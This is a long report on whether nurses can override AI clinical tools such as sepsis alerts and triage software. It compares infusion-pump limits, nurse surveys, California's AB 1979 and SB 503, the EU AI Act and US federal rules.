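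In the illustrative ward, 10 of the 874 patients without an alert are septic, or about 1 in 87. Suppose nurses escalate 20 of the 874 because something looks wrong, and 5 of those turn out to be septic. A quarter of the nurses' calls would be right, about the same as the tool's alerts, and the ward would catch 35 of its 40 septic patients instead of 30. A mistaken escalation takes a colleague's time and may lead to a needless test, whereas mistakenly skipping a sepsis workup can delay treatment.

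Nurses rarely need permission to call for help, so their formal authority is stronger in this direction, but there may be no one available to respond. Nurses at Keck Medicine of USC in Los Angeles prepared to picket over a new acuity system called Clairvia until management conceded in a memo that a registered nurse has the final say on how much nursing a patient needs. Allysha Shin, who works in the neurological intensive care unit there, told Hwang that nurses would now have to enforce this by insisting, for example, that a patient needs their own nurse. That decision takes effect only if the hospital has another nurse to send.

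### What a nurse needs in order to override

A nurse has a real power to override a tool when four conditions hold:

1. The software lets the nurse's decision take effect.
2. The nurse has the authority to make it.
3. The nurse has enough time and information to make it.
4. The nurse can make it without being punished.

The first three conditions match those in the commentary that Duke's governance program summarised. The fourth is separate because a nurse could meet the other three and still follow the suggestion on the screen for fear of losing their job.

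Any one of the four can be missing while the others are present. Suppose a hospital issues a memo like Keck's, but its acuity software has no field for a nurse's own rating. A nurse on a quiet shift who knows the patient well and has the manager's support still can't stop the program from planning the next shift around a wrong rating.

No software blocked Hart, and he had the time and information to object, but he lacked the authority. In the account he gave Scientific American, a physician had to settle the argument. National Nurses United accepts a similar limit in its list of demands, which includes a right for nurses to override AI decisions "within their scope of practice". That would cover a nurse's assessment of a patient but would not allow a nurse to prescribe a different drug.

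Nurses who are allowed to disagree with a tool may not have time to do so. Mitchell said he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts, because he has to call the attending physician and then both of them write a report. In an August 2026 Black Book Research poll of 202 nurses, 57% said they had to produce extra documentation to explain exceptions, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. A busy nurse has a reason unrelated to the patient to agree with a tool if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a phone call and a report.

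Fear alone can also keep a nurse from acting on her judgment. A Kaiser advice nurse took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer. The nurse wanted to stay on the line to comfort her but feared that a long call would lower her monthly performance score and bring a reprimand, so she held back. She told her story anonymously in CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). The software measured the nurse's performance but gave no advice about the patient, and it would not have ended the call. Kaiser denies using average call length to assess performance. If that is true, the nurse held back to avoid a penalty that didn't exist.

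### Infusion pumps and medicine cabinets

Hospitals had written rules about overrides long before they had AI sepsis alerts. Two older systems, which mostly apply fixed rules and make no predictions, show how explicit override rules can be.

A smart infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a rate the nurse programs. It checks the nurse's entry against a library of dose limits. If the entry crosses a soft limit, the pump displays a warning, and the nurse can confirm the entry and proceed. If it crosses a hard limit, the pump won't run the infusion as programmed, and the nurse has to change the entry or program the infusion without the library.

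For a smart pump, a committee decides in advance which limits a nurse may override. At Cincinnati Children's Hospital, neonatologists, pharmacists and neonatal nurse practitioners built the pump's drug library for the newborn intensive care unit, and a medication team reviewed it monthly. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports that 60% of the drugs and fluids in the library had a hard maximum, which a nurse cannot override. A nurse there can find out before the shift starts what the pump will allow, while few sepsis protocols are as clear.

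Nurses override most soft-limit warnings on infusion pumps. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Nurses overrode about 93% of soft-limit warnings and 98% of the related warnings that appear when someone changes the rate sharply. The pumps gave 3.8 million of these warnings in total, and nurses changed the programming after about 136,000 of them, or one in 28.

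The other 27 overrides were not necessarily careless. Staff often raise a dose in steps until it works, and a pump will warn even about steps that everyone expected. The records don't include the nurses' reasons or what happened to the patients.

Souza and colleagues also counted "good catches", meaning alerts that led to reprogramming, and found that 68% came from hard limits. That share is inflated because nobody can override a hard limit, so the researchers counted every hard stop as a catch. It also doesn't measure how many of the original entries would have hurt anyone.

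Melton and colleagues studied more than 370,000 infusion starts over three years. Hard limits stopped 160 attempts to exceed the maximum dose, some by a factor of up to 29. Nurses overrode 79% of the soft warnings about high doses. The researchers reviewed 20 of the hard stops by hand and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. The other 5 may have come from nurses priming the pump, which means filling the tubing with fluid before treatment. Nurses told the researchers they sometimes entered two to four times the dose so that priming would take 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour.

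A hard limit can block someone who knows what they are doing. Nurses can also get around it by switching the pump to a basic mode that skips the dose limits. Nurses in Cincinnati used this mode for 13% of infusion starts. One reason was that the pump's library offered too few of the intravenous fluids that the unit used. Switching to basic mode in effect turns off the safety software for that infusion. Hospitals that want hard limits to work need to keep the library complete enough that nurses seldom have reason to use basic mode.

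"Override" has a different meaning for the automated cabinets from which nurses on many wards take drugs. These cabinets normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order. The override function releases it before the review, so that a patient in an emergency doesn't have to wait. A nurse who uses it is going ahead without a pharmacist's check, rather than disagreeing with a machine's judgment.

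The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory gives examples of what a pharmacist's review can catch. One patient received two doses of Zosyn, a penicillin-type antibiotic, from cabinets before a pharmacist reviewed the order and saw a documented penicillin allergy. In another case, a pharmacist noticed that a patient was allergic to morphine and contacted the physician, but a nurse had already used the override to take the morphine out.

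Hospitals control this power by limiting which drugs it covers. An article on emergency departments, *medication overrides pose much higher level of risk*, includes advice that prescribers, nurses and pharmacists should review the list together and check whether staff are using overrides for real emergencies. The nurse decides whether a patient can wait, but can only take a drug without waiting if the committee has put it on the list. Hospitals could divide authority over AI alerts similarly, by naming the tasks that a nurse may skip without approval and reviewing how often nurses skip them.

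### When a hard limit makes sense

The best argument for a hard limit is that some errors don't involve judgment. A nurse who types 50 instead of 5 didn't choose the larger dose and doesn't know the pump is set to it. A soft warning only works if the nurse stops to notice the mistake, on a device whose warnings are usually safe to override.

Sometimes the warning is misleading. Suppose a patient should receive 10 milligrams of a drug an hour from a bag that contains 2 milligrams per millilitre, but the nurse enters the concentration as 1. The pump will run at 10 millilitres an hour and deliver 20 milligrams an hour, twice the intended dose. It may warn of a "low concentration", which sounds harmless. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* says a nurse may well override this warning, thinking it doesn't matter, and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices has stressed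 the need for a hard minimum for concentration. The nurse has the means and the authority to stop the pump, and perhaps plenty of time, but misunderstands the warning.

Hard limits may also reduce interruptions. Five hospitals in one network added upper hard limits for vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Optimization of intelligent infusion pump technology to minimize vasopressor pump programming errors* (2017), which covers 65,680 programming entries, reports that the rate of pump alerts fell afterwards. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the result is evidence that firmer limits don't always lead to more alerts.

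Little of this applies to a sepsis alert. A pump compares a typed number with a limit that experts have agreed on, and almost no patient needs 29 times the maximum dose. A sepsis tool estimates something nobody can yet see, and on the illustrative ward three in four of its alerts are wrong. A compulsory protocol also makes the nurse give something or take blood, whereas a hard limit only stops the nurse from giving something. The nurse may have seen a reason against following the protocol that isn't in the software's data.

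A hospital could still use hard limits with AI tools, but it might apply them to the software. For example, it could prevent a triage program from lowering an urgency level that a nurse has raised. It could also block a treatment that a protocol calls for, such as a large volume of fluid for a patient on dialysis, until a physician has reviewed it.

### Four cases

Suppose a protocol requires a lactate test within an hour for every patient above a certain score, and the alert has a "dismiss" button. Pressing the button silences the alert, but the test is still due, and an auditor will count it as late if it isn't done within the hour. If the hospital's AI policy calls this button an override, a nurse could reasonably believe that pressing it cancels the test. The second condition fails even though the software appears to meet the first.

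In another hospital, a nurse needs a physician's approval to skip the task, but the physician is in surgery and not answering. If the task waits for the physician, the nurse in effect has a temporary override, but a septic patient's treatment may be delayed. If the task has to go ahead, the nurse has no override while the physician is busy, which is likely to be when the ward is busy too. A hospital can fix this by naming a second physician, or by letting the nurse hold the task for a set time while rechecking the patient. Either option has little downside for a blood draw, and the case for a hold is strong when the task is giving fluids that could build up in the patient's lungs.

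The third nurse has every permission, but the alert comes back every 15 minutes, as often as the Epic model updates its score. Over a 12-hour shift, the nurse might dismiss it 48 times for one patient. At 20 seconds each, this would take 16 minutes, and the interruptions would probably do more harm than the lost time. The nurse can override each alert but can't stop the next one. Silencing the alert for the whole shift is also risky because the patient may get worse for a new reason. San Diego's periods of eight and twelve hours are one compromise. A hospital could also bring the alert back early if the score rises sharply or a new laboratory result arrives.

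The burden of pump alerts can fall unevenly. On one Cincinnati unit, a single baby accounted for three-quarters of all the alerts in one month. A nurse caring for that baby could see far more alerts in a shift than an average such as San Diego's 1.65 per nurse per month would suggest.

In the last case, there is no button on the screen and no protocol. In *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise*, Nogueira and Gleason describe a home health nurse called Maria, who gets alerts on her tablet about a patient with heart failure. The system flagged him as high-risk because his weight and blood pressure were up, but when she hurried over, she found him laughing with his grandson after a weekend of family meals. After three false alarms in a month, she began to delay her response while she worked out whether an alert was real.

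Maria can override the tool without a button, because nothing happens unless she acts. The first condition requires only that the software not block her decision. A button would still be useful, because it would record that she had considered the alert and why she dismissed it. Without that record, whoever maintains the tool can't learn from her decision, and if the patient later dies, the log will contain an unanswered warning. She could also be wrong to override the tool, since weight gain and raised blood pressure can be signs of worsening heart failure, and a habit of waiting will do more harm when an alert is correct.

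### What nurses report

The most widely repeated figure on overrides comes from a survey that National Nurses United ran from 18 January to 4 March 2024. More than 2,300 registered nurses responded, all union members. The union said in its press release that, in facilities that use devices to capture images and sound from patients, 29% were "unable to change assessments or categorizations that are software-generated by A.I.", such as pain scores and wound assessments. The union paraphrased the survey question in the release rather than quoting it.

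A separate question asked about scores that predict a patient's outcome, risk of complications or readiness for discharge, which are closer to the tools that cause most disputes. In facilities that use such scores, 40% of nurses said they were unable to modify them to reflect their own judgment. Both questions are about correcting the output, which is one of the six acts. A nurse may be free to skip the blood draw without being able to change the sepsis score, or the reverse.

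Hwang's article in the union's magazine gave the 29% as the share of nurses who could not override the system when they disagreed with it, without mentioning image and sound devices. Healthcare Brew repeated the figure in a similar form. Nogueira and Gleason, of the Johns Hopkins School of Nursing, then wrote that the union's survey of 2,300 nurses had found that "most can't override the algorithm". The original results don't support this, because neither 29% nor 40% is a majority and neither figure describes all the nurses in the survey.

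In the union's other survey, of 1,042 nurses, only the quarter or so who had already reported harmful choices prompted by AI were asked whether they could override the algorithm. Of these, 65% said they could not do so on their own. The share among all nurses who use such tools could be much lower.

Other surveys have different weaknesses but point to some of the same problems. TechTarget reports that only 38% of nurses in the Black Book poll felt safe overriding AI. This measures the fourth condition, and a nurse could feel unsafe using an override button that works. Just over half said managers used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. The sample was small, and nurses who are unhappy with AI may be more likely to respond.

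Training affects whether nurses have the information they need. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, a survey published by a nursing website, found that only a quarter of nurses were using AI tools at work, and 60% of those said their employer had not trained them adequately. Forty percent said they had no meaningful input into how their workplace chose and deployed AI tools, and another 41% weren't sure whether they did. Many nurses may therefore not know who could switch a tool off, or whom to ask.

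The most detailed recent accounts come from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She has spent all week looking for someone who can override the scheduling software that gave her a shift she didn't want, and has found no one. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

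The report draws on eight focus groups, held between April and June 2026, with 16 registered nurses from six states, followed by a September workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, according to El Financiero. Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't say how common these experiences are. The hospital company HCA Healthcare objected that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure a tool's effects. That objection is fair against any claim about frequency, but weaker against the claim that a particular hospital has no working override, since one well-placed nurse may be enough to establish that.

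HCA and the nurses disagree about whether hospital staff can change the schedules made with Timpani, a tool that HCA developed with the software company Palantir and uses in more than 130 hospitals to plan shifts 30 days ahead. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change them. He said a team in Nashville controlled the schedules, and staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nurse leaders in its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it.

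Timpani assigns nurses and doesn't assess patients, but it affects how much time each nurse has to question the tools that do. WGCU's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) says National Nurses United surveyed 256 nurses who use Timpani and reported that it made understaffed shifts more likely. Nurses protested in Tampa on 2 December to demand that HCA end its contracts with Palantir, which has called the union's claims baseless. Luke and HCA could both be telling the truth if managers can change Timpani's schedules but their staff have never seen them do it. HCA could answer much of the criticism by publishing how often managers change the schedules, and at which hospitals.

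## What the law requires of hospitals

From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 1979 will require California hospitals to protect clinicians' judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote it, and the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, sponsored it. Legislators rewrote the main requirement four times, and the changes matter to any nurse who disagrees with a sepsis alert.

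### How a ban became a duty to take reasonable steps

CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) collects the official digest of each version.

| Version (2026) | What a hospital would have to do |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Use no AI for any activity that needs a licensed person's professional judgment |
| 9 April | Use no AI to replace that judgment |
| 23 April | Ensure that no clinical decision rests solely on a tool's output, and that a professional exercises independent judgment when approving a decision based on one |
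| 17 June | The same, except that the professional need only retain the ability to exercise that judgment |
| 2 July | Take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional retains that ability whenever a tool's output informs care |

The California Nurses Association based its case for a ban on licensing. In its fact sheet on the bill, *A.B. 1979* (2026), the union argues that software holds no licence and no board can discipline it, so a hospital that gives it a nurse's work is in effect letting a machine practise unlicensed. A ban would have protected nurses' jobs as well as their judgment, and the union also pointed to AI agents marketed as replacements for registered nurses at $9 an hour.

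The bill would also have banned tools that leave the nurse in charge. The California Hospital Association's March letter, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), lists early sepsis alerts, risk scores and AI-written handoff summaries among the things the bill would prohibit. San Diego's sepsis alert would have been illegal, even though nothing happens after an alert unless a nurse or physician acts. The hospitals' objection was strong because the ban covered any AI used in work that needs judgment, whether the software made the decision or only informed it.

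The change to "replace" narrowed the ban but left hospitals to guess when an alert replaces a nurse's judgment. Opposition continued, and on 23 April lawmakers replaced the ban with two duties, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains. The first prohibited relying on the AI's output alone, and the second required real judgment at the moment of approval. The term "clinical decision" was broad and included assessing patients and handing them over to colleagues.

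### The dispute over "ensure"

Hospitals then objected to the word "ensure". In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) presented to the Assembly in May the hospital association's argument that the institution would be legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can control. He added that state rules on sharing patient records in practice require hospitals to use software that sorts those records, and that hospitals would have to prove clinicians weren't relying on that software alone.

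Nobody can audit whether a physician thought before accepting an AI recommendation, but employers are already responsible for much of what their staff do. A hospital also decides how many alerts clinicians get, how long they have to read them and what happens if they disagree. Those decisions can make it almost impossible for clinicians to exercise judgment, though they can't guarantee that the judgment is good.

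The later amendments moved the duty onto those conditions, which somewhat weakened the nurses' position. After the June change, a hospital no longer broke the rule just because a clinician approved something without thinking. In July lawmakers deleted the rule against relying solely on an output. They also added "reasonable steps", so a hospital that makes a sensible effort and fails has still complied.

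In July, lawmakers also broadened the duty to cover more of nurses' work. It had applied only to "reviewing and approving a clinical decision", which fits a physician signing off better than it fits a nurse carrying out a task set by an alert. It now applies whenever a tool's output informs care. Lawmakers also banned AI that performs licensed work by itself.

Much of the opposition then ended. The Assembly had passed the April version 48 to 15, while the Senate health committee approved the July amendments 8 to 0. The California Hospital Association ended up neutral, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026). So did the California Medical Association, which had opposed earlier versions, according to *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

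Bonta's evidence supports a stronger law than the one she got. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had advice from a biased model. Those clinicians could still disagree with the model, but many evidently didn't. If the danger is that clinicians will follow bad advice, preserving their ability to judge will only partly address it.

### What the enacted text requires

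Summaries of the act differ, so its exact wording matters. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which adds section 22758.5 to the state's Business and Professions Code. Whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care, a hospital must take reasonable steps so that the licensed provider treating the patient "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" within that provider's scope of practice. The same duty applies to clinics, physicians' offices and group practices.

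For this purpose, a clinical decision support system is an AI system whose prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis aids decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment. This includes sepsis scores and suggested triage levels, but not appointment booking or reminders. Providers include anyone licensed under the part of the code that governs the health professions, so registered nurses count as well as physicians.

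The act requires hospitals to preserve a provider's ability to exercise independent clinical judgment, as Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) correctly states. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) instead describes a duty to ensure that a provider "exercises independent clinical judgment", which is close to the April wording that lawmakers abandoned. A hospital that followed Holland & Knight's account would collect evidence that its clinicians had thought about each output, but under the enacted text it needs evidence only that they were able to.

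The section does not mention overriding an output or define "reasonable steps". The better reading is that the duty protects each provider in "their care of a patient", which would include a bedside nurse. A hospital might argue instead that it complies if one licensed person, probably a physician, can still exercise judgment. Even on the better reading, the duty would protect a nurse only in decisions within a nurse's scope of practice, which usually does not include cancelling a physician's order.

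Enforcement is the weakest part. Holland & Knight states that violations constitute unprofessional conduct, but the section does not contain that phrase. A physician's violation falls under the state's medical boards. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction or restraining order. Boards and enforcement agencies keep any existing powers.

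None of those clauses sets a penalty for a hospital that ignores the main duty, though earlier versions of the bill did. The April version treated violations as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. The July version instead applied the enforcement rules for hospital licences, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) shows. Lawmakers later moved the section out of the Health and Safety Code, and the bill no longer included the hospital penalties.

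Public prosecutors might use California's general unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but a court would have to decide how far it applies here. AB 1979 gives nurses no complaint procedure. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have let workers complain to the state labor commissioner about being punished for an override, on the same day he signed AB 1979.

### Work that AI may not do

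The act's two prohibitions are stricter than its main duty, because taking "reasonable steps" is no defence to breaking them. A hospital may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people, or to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in performing one. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI tools under supervision.

California already allowed only licensed humans to practise medicine (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2026). AB 1979 applies the same idea to nursing and other licensed professions, and makes the institution that deploys the tool responsible.

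Whether AI may perform a function alone depends largely on whether that function needs a licence. World Journal gives prescribing and ordering tests as examples of what AI may not do alone. A California hospital could not copy Utah's program for refilling prescriptions with AI if the software acted without a licensed person's decision. Using software to assign triage levels with no nurse involved would probably be unlawful too, because assessing a new arrival is licensed work. Calculating and displaying a sepsis score probably isn't licensed work. An automatic call to the rapid response team is probably lawful too, because calling for help doesn't require a licence.

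The rule about unlicensed staff makes a similar distinction. A bed alarm may send a nursing assistant to a patient who is trying to get up, but an AI app that told the assistant how to assess the patient for sepsis and what treatment to start would be illegal, even if its advice were good.

The act may do more to deter future products than to change current practice. World Journal, relaying a report in the Mercury News, writes that spokespeople for Bonta and the nurses' union gave no example of a current use that the act would ban. A spokesman for the hospital association said the act preserves clinicians' right to use helpful AI, while the union says employers are already moving nurses' work to software.

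### A compulsory blood draw

Suppose a California hospital adopts the rule Beebe described, under which a nurse must draw blood after a sepsis alert unless a physician agrees otherwise. The ban on AI acting independently probably doesn't apply, because physicians approved the protocol and a nurse takes the blood. This would be less clear if the software placed the order itself and nobody had assessed the patient.

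On the main duty, the hospital could argue that a physician can still cancel the test, and that a nurse had no power to cancel it anyway. The nurse could reply that assessing patients is within a nurse's scope of practice, and that the protocol makes the assessment pointless. The text seems to support the hospital's argument about who can cancel the order, but also the nurse's argument that the assessment must have some effect.

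A policy that lets the nurse pause the draw, record a reason and reach a physician quickly would probably satisfy the duty. A hospital would struggle to defend a policy that threatens nurses with discipline for objecting, or refers them to a physician who never answers. UC Davis says its rules allow a nurse to use clinical judgment and contact the physician. Rules like that look much easier to defend than the ones Beebe describes.

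The April version would have been stricter. It would have required the hospital to change its protocol if a score alone triggers the blood draw, because the decision then rests solely on the AI's output. It would probably have allowed a protocol like Toledo's, in which a nurse first screens the patient and reviews the risk factors.

### Forty approvals in ten minutes

A physician accepts 40 AI recommendations in ten minutes, or 15 seconds each. Under the April version, the hospital would have broken the law if the physician approved them without exercising judgment, but under the enacted text, the hospital's compliance depends on whether the physician could have exercised judgment.

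If the physician had a free afternoon and chose to rush, the hospital can point to the time it provided. But if checking each recommendation against the chart takes three minutes, the full list takes two hours. A hospital that schedules ten minutes for it leaves the physician with very little of the ability that the act protects, even if every item has a working "reject" button.

The physician may not have broken the act. Its main duty falls on institutions and physicians' offices, so an employed physician who clicks through the list is bound mainly by the older standard of care, which requires acting as a reasonably careful physician would. A regulator might also argue that software is performing licensed work independently if a physician always accepts its output without reading it. The hospital's obvious defence would be that a licensed person approved every item. No court can decide this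 before the act takes effect.

### The complaints against Kaiser

A dispute at Kaiser Permanente raises the problem of algorithms that do the work of licensed staff. On 20 July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) filed a complaint with California's Department of Managed Health Care, which oversees health plans, and the US Department of Labor. The union alleges that Kaiser has a "fully autonomous" system for triaging mental health patients across Northern California.

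The system is an online questionnaire called an e-visit. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) reports that patients who think they may have anxiety or depression answer multiple-choice questions, and the software immediately recommends a next step, such as virtual therapy, a health education class or a self-care app. Union members said they had seen no evidence that a licensed clinician reviews the answers before the recommendation appears. One therapist said that people with depression often play down their symptoms, which a clinician might notice from their tone of voice.

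An earlier complaint by the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2025) mainly alleged that Kaiser had assigned unlicensed clerical staff to triage patients by phone. According to the union's press release, *Complaint seeks to stop Kaiser Permanente from using telephone operators to triage* (2025), these staff ask scripted questions and use an algorithm to determine the patient's condition and how soon a therapist needs to see them. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system* that the 2026 filing alleges the practice continues.

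Kaiser rejects the union's description. It told Becker's that no AI in the e-visit diagnoses patients, makes clinical decisions or determines whether care is medically necessary, and that licensed professionals make those decisions. Kaiser also said that therapists and union representatives helped develop the tool, and that every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person.

In a blog post the year before, Kaiser had written that a health professional reviews patients' answers and that patients get a reply within four hours. The union says recommendations arrive almost at once, too fast for anyone to have read the answers. Both accounts could be true if the software makes its recommendation immediately and a clinician reads the answers later, but then the clinician might catch a mistake only after the patient had seen the recommendation. The department is investigating, and Kaiser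 and the union are also in a long contract dispute.

Even after AB 1979 takes effect, it would not automatically settle such a case, because the complaints name Kaiser's health plan and the act binds hospitals, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. A regulator would need to establish which part of Kaiser runs the phone line or the questionnaire.

Both prohibitions apply only to tools that include AI, which California law defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A fixed script, in which a given answer always leads to the same next question, might fall outside that definition. The union's president told Becker's that the system is unlawful whether or not it technically uses AI. That argument fits the existing state law the union relies on, which covers "artificial intelligence, algorithms, or other software tools", but it wouldn't be enough under AB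 1979.

If a clinic's call handler did use AI, reading out the questions would probably be lawful, because that alone requires no licence. But if the AI guided the handler in deciding from the answers that a possibly suicidal patient could wait ten days, the clinic would very likely be breaking the rule on unlicensed staff. The e-visit has no handler, so the issue would be whether the software was doing licensed work independently.

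### Bias that one nurse cannot see

AB 1979 protects judgment about individual patients, but that judgment won't reveal that a tool misses more septic patients in one group than another. Newsom signed SB 503 the same day to address that problem, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026) reproduces the text.

Developers and hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support systems with a known or foreseeable risk of "biased impacts". These are adverse effects on a person, such as worse care or less access to it, based on characteristics such as race or sex. For the systems they identify, developers must try to reduce the risk. They must also give hospitals documents that cover the training data, how they evaluated the tool, its known risks and how to monitor it. Hospitals must monitor those systems regularly and take reasonable and proportionate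 steps against bias.

An early draft of SB 503 would have required developers to have their tools tested for bias at least every three years, according to the California State Senate's analysis. The enacted law sets no interval and has no enforcement clause of its own, though a hospital cannot use compliance with it as a defence to a discrimination claim. The law gives nurses nothing directly, and the developer's documents go to the hospital, which has no duty under the law to show them to the people who receive the alerts.

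### The European Union's rules on oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act puts the first duty on the developer of a high-risk AI system, who must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in a particular case, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

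Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The hospital must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system in the workplace. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

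These articles protect overrides better than AB 1979 does. The developer has to supply a working control, and the hospital has to appoint someone with the authority to use it. But the hospital could choose a physician or an off-site team, and a bedside nurse it didn't choose would gain little beyond advance notice of the system.

High-risk systems include software for triaging emergency patients and AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into the second group. Under the act as passed in 2024, the rules would start to apply on 2 August 2026 for triage systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for triage and 2 August 2028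 for devices.

Under either timetable, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply in December 2026 to a sepsis score regulated as a medical device. For emergency triage software, they apply from August 2026 under the original timetable or from the end of 2027 under the delayed one. Systems already on the market at the start date will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

### What US federal rules add

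The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a tool counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must make recommendations to a health care professional and let that person independently review the basis for them, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals.

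The agency replaced its 2022 guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The new guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the rest of the test.

Independent review can be difficult with sepsis alerts. San Diego's alert lists the main reasons for a score, so a nurse can check them against the patient's condition, but Sepsis Watch at Duke gave no reasons. Even a list of reasons may not be enough for independent review when an alert calls for action within minutes. In its 2022 guidance, the agency treated software that warns of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device, and it cleared TREWS as one in May 2026.

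Hospitals can still buy software that fails the test, but the developer must first satisfy the rules for medical devices, which often involves getting the agency's clearance. The agency may have good evidence that a cleared tool is accurate on average, but a nurse using it still can't check its reasoning or tell why it flagged a particular patient. The test affects how the software is regulated and doesn't give nurses any power over it.

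Federal anti-discrimination law applies to hospitals' use of clinical AI. A 2024 rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, health care organisations that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

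An early version of SB 503 placed much the same duty on California's providers. California Hospital Association's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson, D-San Diego)* described that duty as "already required by federal law". The version that passed goes further by binding developers and covering tools that produce biased results without using any of those characteristics as an input.

Veterans' hospitals must follow additional rules because a federal agency runs them. Memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets rules for how agencies manage "high-impact" AI, which includes tools for diagnosing patients or assessing their risk. Agencies had until April 2026 to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, continued monitoring, training for the people who operate the tool, and human oversight with a way to intervene. If a tool doesn't meet the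 requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

That is a stronger consequence than any AB 1979 specifies for hospitals. But the memo is a White House instruction to federal agencies, and a later administration can withdraw it without Congress's approval. It doesn't apply to private hospitals, and a nurse at a veterans' hospital can't use it to claim a personal right to override a tool.

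### The rules side by side

None of these rules gives a bedside nurse an individually enforceable right to override a tool. AB 1979 comes closest for nurses in general, because its duty covers every licensed provider. Article 26 could do more for a nurse whom the hospital assigned to oversee the system.

| Rule | Who has the duty | When it applies | What a nurse gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
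| AB 1979, main duty | Hospital | In use | Protection for judgment within a nurse's scope, through the hospital's duty | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1979, prohibitions | Hospital | In use | Licensed work stays with licensed people | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| SB 503 | Developer and hospital | In design and in use | Nothing directly | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developer | In design | Controls to override and stop, if the nurse is an assigned overseer | Not yet applied to medical devices; start date for triage depends on the delay |
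| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospital | In use | Authority, if the nurse is an assigned overseer; otherwise advance notice | Same as Article 14 |
| FDA test for decision support | Developer | In design | Possibly an explanation of the output, but no right to one | Guidance revised in January 2026 |
| Section 1557 rule | Hospital | In use | Nothing directly | Compliance due since May 2025 |
| Memo M-25-21 | Federal agency, including veterans' hospitals | Before and during use | Training and a route for human intervention, but no personal right | Minimum practices due since April 2026 |

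## What union contracts and hospital policies promise

AB 1979 gives California nurses no way to complain about a hospital that ignores it, but a union contract usually provides one. If a hospital breaks a clause, the union can file a grievance, a formal complaint that managers have to answer. If the union rejects the answer, it can usually take the dispute to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. Since 2024, nurses at several US hospitals have bargained for clauses on AI. Most US nurses have no union, so these clauses protect only a minority. Unions and newspapers have described most of the clauses in just a sentence or two, which is enough to tell what kind of promise a hospital made but not how far it goes.

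### Five kinds of clause

| Clause | What the hospital promises | Stage | How the union enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | To tell the union before a tool arrives | Purchase | Grievance over the missing notice |
| Review before introduction | To let nurses examine a tool, and sometimes reject it | Design and purchase | Joint committee, or a grievance if the hospital skips the review |
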